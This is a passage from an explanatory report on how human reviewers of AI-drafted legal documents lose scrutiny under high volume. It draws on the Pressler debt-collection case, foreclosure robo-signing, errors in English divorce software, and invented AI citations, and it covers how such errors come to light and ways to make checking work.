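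A judge has more reason to keep forming her own view of a defendant's risk score than a conveyancer has to keep forming one of title summaries that have been accurate for months. The score is a prediction that nobody can yet verify, and the judge may know something about the defendant that the formula leaves out. She also has to weigh public safety and punishment, which are matters of judgment. The conveyancer can check a summary against the register, and most entries have one right answer.

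Outsiders may not notice when a human reviewer stops scrutinising an AI's output. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised it.

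## Volume and time: what a check becomes when one person approves hundreds of files

The court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case, but in two American episodes that predate generative AI, reviewers approved court papers within seconds or signed them unread.

### Four seconds for a lawsuit

In 2011 Midland Funding, a debt buyer, claimed that Daniel Bock owed $8,021.57 on a credit card. Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey debt-collection law firm, sued him on Midland's behalf. Bock settled that case for $3,000 but also sued the firm in federal court under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which forbids debt collectors to mislead people. He argued that the lawyer's signature on the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, falsely implied that a lawyer had properly reviewed the claim.

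Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) described in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* how the firm produced its complaints. Midland sent the debtor's details electronically. Software and staff without legal qualifications checked that the details were complete, that the debtor was not dead or bankrupt, and that the time limit for suing had not passed. A team then merged the data into a standard form and put the complaint in a queue for the one lawyer who approved New Jersey cases. He saw the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the data, with any warnings, on another. If everything seemed in order, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing.

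He reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and as many as 1,000 on some days. On the day he dealt with Bock's, he reviewed 673, approved 663 and rejected 10. Computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

An eight-hour day would allow about 43 seconds for each of 673 complaints, so volume alone doesn't explain a four-second check. At that speed, all of them would take only 45 minutes. A longer look would also have revealed little, because the software had filled in the complaint from the same data that appeared on the lawyer's other screen. A wrong balance in Midland's records would have appeared in both places. Finding it would have required other evidence, and nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the contract that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland.

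The one-page complaint contained a visible mistake. Its wording implied that the bank that issued the card was a defendant, which McNulty attributed to the firm's template. The mistake seems to have done no harm, but it got past every stage of the process.

McNulty ruled against the firm. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it, made a reasonable inquiry, and formed a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim. American courts call this standard "meaningful attorney involvement". McNulty set no minimum time, but wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it". He did not object to automation or support staff. The ruling did not depend on whether Bock owed the money, because the false statement was the complaint's implied claim that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved.

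An earlier New York decision that McNulty discussed, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz*, was stricter. The judge required the lawyer to look at the credit agreement and the client's own file, and held that somebody else's review could not replace the lawyer's. Pressler argued that consumer debt cases were simple enough for forms and computers. That is reasonable for bankruptcies and addresses, which software can look up, but not for a fact that appears only in a contract nobody has opened.

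The firm appealed the award of $1,000, the most the statute allowed. Two federal agencies told the Third Circuit that four seconds was too short for a lawyer to form a professional judgment, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). In 2016 the court set the award aside without deciding how much review a complaint needs. The Supreme Court had just clarified that people must have suffered concrete harm to sue in federal court, and the Third Circuit wanted McNulty to consider whether Bock had. McNulty (2017) found in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* that he had, and restored the judgment. McNulty then refused to reconsider, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, even though the firm offered a law professor's opinion that its lawyer had met the ethical standard for signing.

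A debtor who brought the same claim today might find it harder to get a court to hear it. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a decision, based on Third Circuit precedent, that a person can't sue over a misleading statement that caused only confusion. That case was about a collection letter, so it doesn't settle whether the same rule applies to complaints.

Bock's file was one of many. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Pressler had brought hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, after reviews that sometimes lasted less than 30 seconds. The firm won the vast majority by default. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and two partners agreed to pay $1 million and to stop suing unless they had reviewed documents about the particular debt. *CFPB Settles with Law Firm* (2015), by the law firm Goodwin, describes a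 similar case in Georgia, in which the regulator alleged that one lawyer signed about 1,300 complaints a week.

### Affidavits that nobody read

"Robo-signing" is the popular name for signing sworn documents without checking the facts in them. It occurred in foreclosures, in which a lender takes a home after the borrower stops paying. In about half of US states, foreclosures go through the courts, and an employee of the mortgage company often signs an affidavit, or sworn statement, that the company holds the mortgage and the borrower is behind on payments. Courts routinely decided these cases on the papers alone.

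The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated the five largest companies that handled government-insured mortgages. The resulting *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that some of the bank's employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day. Most checked only that their own name was correct. Notaries, who are supposed to watch people sign, stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, routinely without seeing the signer.

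Signers told Wells Fargo's management that they could not handle the workload, but in March 2008 management cut the time for processing an affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2. Signers received their papers at 9 a.m. and had to finish by noon, and an email suggested setting aside 30 minutes. They often had more than 100 affidavits, so anyone who kept to 30 minutes had less than 18 seconds for each.

In the closest thing to an experiment in either episode, one middle manager tried to find out how many staff a proper check would need. She and her team began reading the affidavits and verifying the figures before signing, and planned to continue for two weeks. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to stop, before she had the answer.

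The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes a team leader at another company who signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that one manager at Bank of America signed 67,908 documents in two years, which is roughly 136 every working day.

Many of Wells Fargo's signers had little relevant experience. One "vice president of loan documentation" had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Jeffrey Stephan, the team leader at Ally, had worked for mortgage companies since 1992 and had spent three years handling foreclosure files at its mortgage business, GMAC. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said his training for the signing job had lasted three days,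 signing was his only part in foreclosures, and he didn't remember signing the affidavit in front of him.

Some signers relied on earlier stages of the process. A Chase bank employee testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. A conveyancer who approves a report because the software has already compared it with the register is relying on an earlier stage in much the same way.

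The practice came to light because a few borrowers contested their foreclosures and their lawyers questioned the signers under oath. Stephan described his routine in a Florida case in December 2009 and again in the Maine case in June 2010. Ally suspended evictions in 23 states that September. In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies over their foreclosure practices, and a federal court approved it in April.

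These HUD reviews show that the check had disappeared, but neither counted how many affidavits contained a wrong figure, so they don't give a miss rate. An unread affidavit can be accurate, and Ally said in October 2010 that it had so far found no inappropriate foreclosures.

In October 2010, Wells Fargo began training its signers to verify the data. The inspector general was still concerned that signers might be comparing the affidavit with an on-screen summary instead of the underlying account records. Pressler's use of two monitors had the same weakness. An office that uses AI would too, if the reviewer compared an AI-drafted title report with an AI-generated summary of the same title.

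### How the check gets shorter

If each person's weekly quota rises and the working day stays the same, the time for each file must fall, even if no manager tells reviewers to stop reading. Under a fixed fee, which is common in conveyancing, the firm earns the same whether the check takes ten minutes or two. Targets add to the pressure because a manager can count finished files every evening but can't count the errors that reviewers missed. At Wells Fargo, checking files created a backlog within days, while the legal consequences of not checking them took years to appear.

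The software can also make approval easier than rejection. Pressler's lawyer could approve, sign and send a complaint by typing two letters. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people objected less often when they had to supply the right figure with each objection. A default setting can have a similar effect. On the website in the Los Angeles trial, running out of time counted as approval.

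The effort of rejecting a file matters more as the pace increases. If querying a client takes 20 minutes, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file falls two files behind with each query, while one who spends two minutes on each falls ten behind.

In the following example, one reviewer has 30 hours (1,800 minutes) a week for checking, and 5% of the files contain an error. Lijo's formula for checking time gives the share of errors she finds, again with an average of 5 minutes to find one.

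| Files a week | Minutes per file | Share of errors found | Faulty files approved each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 | 95% | 0.3 of 6 |
| 180 | 10 | 86% | 1.2 of 9 |
| 360 | 5 | 63% | 6.6 of 18 |
| 900 | 2 | 33% | 30 of 45 |

When the workload rises from 180 to 900 files, the number of faulty files she approves rises about 25-fold, because there are five times as many errors to find and she is about five times as likely to miss each one. The office would need five reviewers to give each of the 900 files ten minutes. With only one, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to keep the share of faulty files going out the same as at 180 files. On this timetable, the Georgia lawyer's 1,300 complaints would get 83 seconds each.

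The formula is an assumption, and nobody has fitted it to legal reviewers. It is probably too pessimistic to assume that a reviewer divides her time equally, since a sensible one would spend longer on a complicated lease than on a simple freehold house. But she has to recognise which files are complicated, and a difficult title may look simple when the AI has left something out.

### Caseloads and pressure in conveyancing

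A limited search found no reliable recent figure for the average conveyancer's caseload. Totals for whole firms, such as ONP's, can't be used to work it out, because firms divide the work differently.

Rob Hailstone, who has spent more than 50 years in conveyancing, writes in Legal Futures' *Conveyancing's consistency problem is about pressure, not skills* (2026) that a conveyancer once had 10 or 12 things to deal with in a transaction and now has 20 or 30, including identity checks, the source of the buyer's money and the lender's requirements.

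Hailstone also cites figures from the estate agency group Connells on how long sales take. The average sale now needs more than 100 days to get from an accepted offer to the exchange of contracts, and a leasehold sale about 155. Slower sales increase the number of open files even if no more clients arrive, because

**open files = new files per week × weeks each file stays open**

A conveyancer who took on, say, five purchases a week would have about 71 open at once if each stayed open for 100 days, and about 111 if each took 155. Not every open file needs attention every day, but she may have forgotten the details of any file she returns to after a fortnight.

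It is also unclear how much checking is enough. Hailstone describes a sale in which the first buyer's lawyers sent six enquiries about the contract papers. The sale fell through for other reasons, and the next buyer's lawyers sent 46 about the same papers. He doesn't think either firm was wrong. This is one anecdote from someone promoting an initiative to agree common standards, but it suggests why a check could shrink unnoticed. If competent firms differ that much, a supervisor may not be able to tell an efficient review from a hurried one.

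Hailstone also sees an opposing pressure, with conveyancers collecting extra documents because a thick file is easier to defend to a regulator, even when the extra pages don't protect the client. The reviewer then has more to search in the same time.

### What lawyers say about their reliance on AI

LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, surveyed 543 legal professionals for a report published in September 2026. According to Hilborne (2026), in *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*, 83% were concerned about inaccurate or invented information from AI, up from 57% at the beginning of 2024. Of those surveyed, 52% worried about becoming too reliant on AI, and 27% worried that the quality of their work would decline. One in ten described themselves as dependent on AI to do their jobs; in large law firms, the figure was 15%.

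The respondents included in-house lawyers, barristers and people at small and large firms. Hilborne gives no separate results for conveyancing or probate, and doesn't describe how LexisNexis chose the sample. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the share who said they used it for legal work (94%).

The survey measured opinions, not behaviour. A worried lawyer may check more carefully, or may be worried because she has no time to check. Only 9% were concerned that AI would give them more work to review, which is surprisingly low given that 62% used it to summarise documents and 53% to draft them. Some respondents may expect review to replace drafting without adding to their total workload, and others may not count checking as a separate task.

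A much smaller study comes from Positive Group, a behavioural consultancy that worked with researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports the consultancy's warning that dependence on AI is impairing lawyers' judgment, especially among juniors who use it for routine work. The evidence is interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial firms such as Baker McKenzie, held in September and October 2025. The leaders can describe what they fear or have noticed in their own firms, but 16 interviews can't establish how common impaired judgment is, and Positive Group advises organisations on this kind of problem.

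### Losing the skill to spot a fault

After months of approving AI drafts, a reviewer might miss an error even when she looks for it, because she now writes few reports herself and has lost some of the knowledge that writing them gave her. A reviewer who is only complacent could still find the error if she looked.

Juniors may never acquire that knowledge. Stevie Cline, in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that lawyers learn to review documents by drafting them and having a senior colleague correct their mistakes. A trainee who starts as a reviewer has to judge work that she couldn't yet produce herself. In conveyancing, she might check hundreds of AI-drafted reports without ever having to decide which clauses in a lease a buyer needs to know about. Cline adds that AI tends to improve the work of the weakest lawyers most, so a supervisor who sees only the finished documents may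 not notice what a junior hasn't learned. Cline has not tested this argument by measuring lawyers' skills.

Measured evidence of skill loss comes from other professions, so it applies to law only by analogy. Cline cites a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues in which airline pilots' manual flying depended more on how recently they had flown by hand than on their total hours. By that analogy, a conveyancer's 20 years of experience would protect her less if she had not read a whole lease in the past year.

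The best-known recent example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

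The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have contributed to the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the later one, which could have left the doctors with less time or energy. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from comparing a report with a register. The closest legal equivalent would be a conveyancer who is used to reading leases with AI highlighting and then has to read one without it.

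Skill loss would also make over-reliance harder to measure. If a reviewer becomes worse at the unaided task, the gap between her results with and without AI can narrow even though more errors reach clients. An office that tested its staff only after a year with AI might conclude that the software did little harm.

By contrast, law students in the Minnesota trial who had used AI to synthesise legal materials did better on a later task without AI. The trial was short and the students still had to do their own analysis, so it doesn't show what a year of approving drafts would do. But it suggests that AI can help people learn when they have to use the material afterwards.

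### Whether the saved time goes to harder files

Supporters of AI reply that it should give reviewers more time for difficult work, and in the example office it could. Suppose the office keeps to 180 files a week and AI cuts the drafting of each report from 40 minutes to 2, saving 114 hours. If the office spent only a tenth of that time on checking, each file would get nearly 14 minutes instead of 10, and the share of errors missed would fall from about 14% to 6%. It could do better still by giving most of the extra time to long leases and other awkward titles.

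Some evidence supports part of this, since the Los Angeles students worked faster with AI and missed somewhat fewer defects. HM Land Registry has the same aim for its caseworkers. Neither example shows that an office moved the saved hours to harder files or caught more errors by doing so.

Some firms, such as Keith and LEXcelerate, have instead planned for each person to handle more cases or for lawyers to spend less time on each one. Clients would benefit from lower prices and shorter waits, and LEXcelerate's 15 minutes may be enough for a simple remortgage. But a firm that uses the time it saves to take on more files can't also use that time to check them.

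## Why errors in uncontested work stay hidden, and how they come to light

Courts, registries and lenders later catch many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. In an uncontested matter, though, the people with a reason to look for errors seldom have the documents they need to find them, so a mistake that gets past the first official may last for years.

### What officials check and what they take on trust

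Staff who handle a probate application can check the form against the original will, but they know much less about the estate. In England and Wales, the application gives total values instead of a list of accounts, and executors of many estates that owe no inheritance tax don't have to send the tax authority full details. Staff therefore have no figure that would reveal a forgotten savings account. They also rely on the executors' signed statement that this is the last will, though an undiscovered later will would normally override it.

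HM Land Registry compares a transfer deed with its own register. Staff can see whether the seller is the registered owner, whether a witness has signed, and whether the buyer has met the conditions of any restriction. They generally accept signatures as genuine and rely on conveyancers to verify who the parties are. They have no record of what the buyers wanted. If two buyers asked for separate shares but the deed makes the survivor the owner of the whole house, the registry will normally register the deed as it stands.

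When a claimant requests default judgment, court staff take the claimant's word for the debt and often for the defendant's address. In England and Wales, a claimant can often serve papers at the defendant's last known address. If the defendant has moved, the deadline to respond may pass before she hears of the claim, and her file looks the same as that of someone who chose not to answer.

Officials send papers back when they find a fault, so firms get feedback, but only about faults that officials can see. A conveyancer whose deed lacks a witness will hear from the registry and probably won't repeat the mistake. If she leaves a covenant out of a report to a buyer, she hears nothing and has good reason to think she did the job properly.

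### Why the people affected seldom notice

Outside the courts and registries, the person best placed to notice an error is usually the one it harms.

| Document | Who might notice | What stands in the way | When the error may surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probate application | A beneficiary | She usually sees neither the form nor the bank papers | Someone finds the missing account, or she asks for the estate accounts |
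| Report on title | The buyer | She relies on the report because she can't interpret the register herself | She plans an extension, remortgages or sells |
| Default judgment | The defendant | He may not have received the claim, or may not know the right sum | A lender refuses him credit, or his employer starts deducting money from his wages |
| Will | The testator (the person who made it) | He may never read it again after signing | He dies, and the executors read it |

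A defendant who knows he owes about £3,000 may not realise that a judgment for £3,400 includes interest the claimant had no right to. Even if he suspects an error, he may not challenge it, because that will take time and perhaps a lawyer. In Los Angeles, outside auditors had to reread the files to find the defective default judgments described earlier.

A firm may never hear of an error in its title report, even after someone else finds it. When the buyer later sells the house, her new conveyancer may find a covenant the report missed and arrange an insurance policy for the next owner, which is cheaper than a dispute with the firm. The buyer may also be too late to sue. In England and Wales, a client generally has six years to bring a negligence claim, or three years from learning of the problem if that ends later, but no more than 15 years from the negligent act.

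An error in a will takes effect once the person who knew what the will should have said is dead. In 1999 a solicitor brought Alfred and Maureen Rawlings two almost identical wills, in which each left everything to the other and then to Terry Marley, whom they treated as a son. The solicitor mistakenly gave each of them the other's will. The couple and two witnesses signed, and nobody noticed. The mistake was still undiscovered when Mrs Rawlings died in 2003 and her estate passed to her husband. It emerged only after he died in 2006. The couple's own sons argued that his will was invalid, and Marley had to go to the Supreme Court, which ruled in his favour in 2014.

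### Three errors in divorce work

Official documents describe three errors in English divorce work in unusual detail. Faulty software caused two, and a slip at a law firm caused the third. None involved generative AI, but they show how an error passes through a busy system in which people rely on forms and portals.

When a court has to divide a couple's money, each spouse fills in Form E, a statement of what they own and owe. The version on the government's website calculated the totals automatically. In December 2015 the Ministry of Justice learned that the calculator failed to deduct certain debts, which made a person's net assets look larger than they were. *Family Justice*, a minister's statement to Parliament (Vara, 2016), reports that the faulty formula was online from April 2014 to mid-December 2015, and that an earlier version of the form had the same fault from April 2011 to January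 2012. Court staff checked 36,527 cases with forms from those periods and found a wrong total in 3,638 (10%), of which 2,235 had already closed.

Someone outside the courts found the error. According to The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch could affect*, Nicola Matheson-Durrant of the Family Law Clinic in Ascot noticed a problem with a client's figures and told the ministry. Anyone with a calculator could have found it, since the form showed the assets and debts as well as the total. But family lawyers, who were the most likely to notice, may seldom have used the ministry's version of the form. New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015) cites Kim Beatson, head of family law at the firm Anthony Gold, who said that they tended not to use it.

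Opponents are a good check only on errors that harm them. The opposing spouse also had little reason to object, because the mistake exaggerated how much the other person could afford to pay.

The figure of 3,638 counts faulty forms. It doesn't show how many settlements were wrong because, as Vara points out, couples complete Form E early in a case and often dispute or replace its figures later. By 21 January 2016, 51 people had emailed the ministry about their own cases. If the ministry had waited for complaints, it would have learned of very few of the faulty forms.

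The second error affected one couple. On 3 October 2023 someone at the law firm Vardags meant to apply for a client's final divorce order through the government's online portal but opened another client's file. McFarlane (2024), in *Williams v Williams*, records that the application went in at 5.14pm and the system granted the order at 5.35pm. The firm discovered its mistake two days later. The husband found out after eight days, although HMCTS had sent him a letter on the day of the order.

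The Williamses had been eligible for a final order since 21 September, so nothing in the application would have looked wrong to the court. The wife had not instructed her solicitors to apply, but only her dealings with them would have shown this. McFarlane observed that nothing on the face of the order suggested an error. The couple were also in a contested dispute over money, with lawyers on both sides, but this gave no protection because the firm could apply for the final order without notifying the other side.

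The first attempt to correct the error produced another faulty document. On 17 October a deputy district judge made an order meant to cancel the divorce, but it left out the wording that would have done so. The order also contained the phrase "our client", which suggests that someone had copied it from the solicitors' application. When the wife's solicitors found this order on the portal in November, they told the husband's side that the couple were still married. The husband disagreed. The Law Gazette reports that in April 2024 the High Court refused to set the divorce aside, citing the public interest in certainty.

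The third case involved a simple rule that nobody in England and Wales can apply for a divorce in the first year of marriage. The courts have long held that the earliest day to apply is the day after the first anniversary. McFarlane and Roberts (2024) explain in *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples* that the portal should have enforced this rule, but from 6 April 2022 it accepted applications made on the anniversary itself. A judge noticed one such application in November 2022. HMCTS corrected the software and dealt with that case but did not look for others.

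In April 2024 a legal adviser at the court found another early application. This time HMCTS searched its records and identified 96, of which 79 had already led to final orders. At least 11 of the people involved had remarried. The High Court decided that the orders were voidable, meaning they stood unless a court cancelled them, and declared that the marriages had ended, according to Matrix Chambers' *79 final divorce orders held to be voidable rather than void*. McFarlane and Roberts concluded that a proper search in November 2022 would probably have prevented all or almost all of the 79 orders.

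### When each check relies on the one before

Each of those early applications had got through the portal and then past three people. A member of the court's staff checked and issued it, a legal adviser certified that the couple qualified for a divorce, and a district judge made the conditional order. This was the last judicial step, because the final order was administrative. The judge's step added little, since the lists contained several hundred cases and judges had neither the time to consider each one nor the job of doing so.

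A sequence like this looks very safe if the checks are independent. Suppose 300 files contain an error and each check misses 30% of the errors that reach it. Then 90 faulty files get past the first check, 27 past the second and about 8 past the third. But if the second and third people assume the first was careful, and each catches only 10% of the remaining errors, 81 get past the second check and about 73 past the third. These rates are hypothetical, but the difference between 8 and 73 comes entirely from the later checkers' reliance on the first.

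Staff and advisers in the divorce cases had a good reason to rely on the portal. Mishcon de Reya recalls that one promised advantage of moving divorce online was that people who didn't meet the criteria would be unable to apply. A member of staff who believed this might reasonably have spent her time on something else. The judgment doesn't say why staff and advisers missed the dates, so complacency is a plausible but unproven explanation.

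Two other features of the process could have had the same effect. First, applications waited days or weeks before staff issued them, so anyone who compared the wedding date with the date of issue would have seen an interval of more than a year, even though the couple had applied a day too soon. Second, the error was very rare. The portal handled just under 10,000 divorces a month, so the 92 early applications from before the repair amounted to roughly one in 800, well below the rate at which people missed many targets in the visual search experiments.

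The other four cases arose after the repair. The applicants had typed the wrong wedding date, and staff noticed and entered the right one, but nobody realised that the corrected date made the application premature. Presumably the portal had tested only the date originally entered. An office that uses AI could make the same mistake if a paralegal corrects a figure after the software has checked the document. The record would show that the document had passed, even though the software had checked only the uncorrected version.

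Adding a reader can also weaken the earlier checks, since people may take less care when they know someone else will look. They may also search properly but notice less. In a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch, people inspected images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot had marked the defects it found. Late in the task, people who worked with the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than people who worked alone, although both groups examined the boards about as thoroughly. Inspecting circuit boards is very different from reading legal papers, but the second inspector is in much the same position.

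Even careful checks can all miss the same error if they share a source. The complaint and the data summary on the Pressler lawyer's two monitors, for example, came from the same source. A further check helps most when the person making it looks at different evidence. Matheson-Durrant found the Form E error because she was looking at her client's figures, not at whether the form was complete.

### How opponents and judges expose invented citations

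In contested work, opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to check for errors. The AI error that courts discuss most often is the invented citation, a reference to a case that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

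Firms with safeguards can also miss AI errors. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. In a letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), the firm admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations. The firm required lawyers to complete training before using AI, and its manual told them to verify everything the AI produced, but nobody followed those rules when preparing the motion. The firm's separate review of legal citations then missed the false ones, along with other mistakes that people had apparently made.

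The partner who signed Sullivan & Cromwell's letter of apology to the judge learned of the AI-generated errors on 16 April, a week after filing. The firm's own safeguards had missed them. He thanked Boies Schiller Flexner for raising them, and *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) identifies that firm as opposing counsel. Sullivan & Cromwell then reread its other filings in the case and found clerical errors, including wrong references in witness statements. It didn't think AI had caused these, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone outside the firm had complained about them.

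Judges also find invented cases. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this* quotes a high court judge who sensed something odd in a brief, looked up a case number, and found that it did not exist. Another judge said that courts could once trust briefs but now have to check whether each precedent is real. The Intellectual Property Court of Korea found that all eight precedents in one filing were false, in a case handled by a lawyer with 27 years' experience.

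Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such errors. The list contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data. Hicks wrote in November that more than 800 of the listed decisions involved licensed lawyers (*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Most of the others involved people representing themselves.

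Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, apart from a few cases in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It isn't intended to count every false citation. Some entries record only a warning, and by Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers led to a professional sanction.

An invented citation is also unusually easy to expose. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, offers a free tool for looking up American cases, so anyone with a copy of the brief can check whether a case exists. But someone has to read a real decision carefully to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Finding a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's position, and an opponent who benefits from the concession has no reason to mention it. The list is therefore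 a poor guide to how often AI makes these subtler mistakes, even in contested work.

The evidence in a routine file is usually private. A beneficiary can't look up the dead person's bank letters the way an opponent can look up a case in a public database.

### The search for AI errors in uncontested files

No published case appears to trace an error in an uncontested probate application, title report or land registration to generative AI. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a list of confirmed and suspected AI errors and false citations in the UK. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) breaks down his 100 entries by the body concerned. Employment tribunals account for 24 and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against many official decisions, 21. The Probate Service and HM Land Registry don't appear.

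The closest match is a group of seven entries from the UK Intellectual Property Office, which registers trade marks and patents. But that group includes appeals, so at least some of the entries come from disputes. Lee sorts his court and tribunal entries by court, not by subject, so some may concern wills or land, but those cases too would have reached a court or tribunal.

*Matter of Weber*, the New York estates case mentioned earlier, did involve AI, but it was also a dispute. An expert witness testified that he had used a chatbot to check his calculations, and the judge then examined its reliability. If the estate had been undisputed, nobody would have questioned the witness.

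The lack of published cases is weak evidence that AI makes few errors in routine files. Lists like Charlotin's and Lee's draw on written decisions, and uncontested work seldom produces one. A probate clerk who notices a wrong name sends the application back without writing a judgment, and she has no particular reason to ask whether software or a paralegal made the mistake. A firm that finds its own error may correct it quietly.

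Even in litigation, the origin of an error is often unclear. In nearly four in five of the American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that the use of AI was only implied (321 entries) or the tool was unidentified (145). A misspelt executor's name or a wrong ground rent is even harder to trace, since people have always made such mistakes.

### What a count of known errors measures

A firm may start assessing its reviewers by counting complaints, insurance claims and rejected applications. The following calculation uses hypothetical figures to show what such a count can miss.

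Suppose a firm handles 10,000 files in a year and 3% of the drafts contain an error. Reviewers catch 70% of the 300 errors, so 90 faulty files go out. If 10% of those errors come to light within a year, the firm hears of 9. If every file had an opponent who exposed 80% of the errors that got through, it would hear of 72. The general formula is

**known errors = files × prevalence × miss rate × share that come to light**

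which for the uncontested files gives 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 9.

The firm knows how many files it handled and how many errors it heard about, but it usually doesn't know the other three quantities. Nine known errors could therefore mean that 18 faulty files went out and half came to light, or that 180 went out and 5% came to light. A manager who divides nine by 10,000 gets an error rate of 0.09%, but the true rate in the example is 0.9%.

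Comparing offices can be just as misleading. Each office in the next table handles 10,000 files, of which 3% contain an error.

| Office | Miss rate | Faulty files that go out | Share that come to light | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested work | 30% | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Contested work | 30% | 90 | 80% | 72 |
| Uncontested work, hurried review | 60% | 180 | 10% | 18 |

The hurried office sends out twice as many faulty files as the office with contested work but hears about a quarter as many errors. Its manager might conclude that review is going well and raise the quota again.

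Delay makes the count even harder to interpret. If a firm starts using AI in January, many of the complaints it receives that year will concern files from before the change, so they can't show whether the AI has made things better or worse. With wills, the relevant complaints may arrive decades later.

Charlotin's list raises a similar problem on a larger scale. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By October the total was about three times the December figure. More lawyers and litigants were probably filing invented citations, but judges had also learned to look for them, and people could report new cases to a well-known database. The totals alone don't show how much each of these contributed to the increase.

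A problem at the English courts shows how much an error count can change when someone starts looking. A community penalty breach warrant authorises the arrest of a person who failed to attend court over an alleged breach of, for example, a community sentence. If court staff process the warrant wrongly, the authority that makes the arrest may learn of the warrant late or never, and the person named in it is unlikely to complain.

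Officials told Michael Gove, then justice secretary, about one such error on 26 January 2016, according to his letter *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*. Staff then checked all 725 live warrants in Greater Manchester and found 51 more errors, which Gove blamed on particular employees who had ignored procedures. A wider check brought the number of warrants examined to 4,054 and found another 69 errors outside Greater Manchester, 47 of them in the London region.

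The number of known errors had risen from one to 121, mostly because staff had checked warrants that nobody had questioned. According to the same letter, the investigation into Form E had also uncovered a similar calculator fault in another form, with three affected cases from a search of 459. A law firm can similarly recheck a random sample of its finished files. Its count of known errors will probably rise at first, even if its reviewers are getting better.

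## Ways to make checking work, and the evidence for each

An office can learn what its reviewers miss by rechecking finished files, but by then clients have already relied on the work. It can also change how reviewers check files so that they find more errors before the files go out. Hardly anyone has tested these changes on routine legal files, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports and laboratory tasks.

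Many firms start with training and a written instruction to verify everything, but neither guarantees that anyone will. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, an American case that Williams discusses, a firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one lawyer still filed hallucinations. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much checking that tool and task required. Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026) describes an English small claim in which a firm filed faulty AI-generated citations and opposing counsel found them. The firm's director gave the court a statement saying that the firm had tightened its procedures, and attached a certificate from an online AI course, but the statement's declaration of truth used outdated wording.

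### Quotations linked to the source page

A drafting tool can show the passage behind each statement, with a link to the page. A conveyancer checking the ground rent then sees the sentence from the lease instead of searching 80 pages for it. Ordinary code can confirm that the passage appears in the lease, as it did in the Los Angeles assistant.

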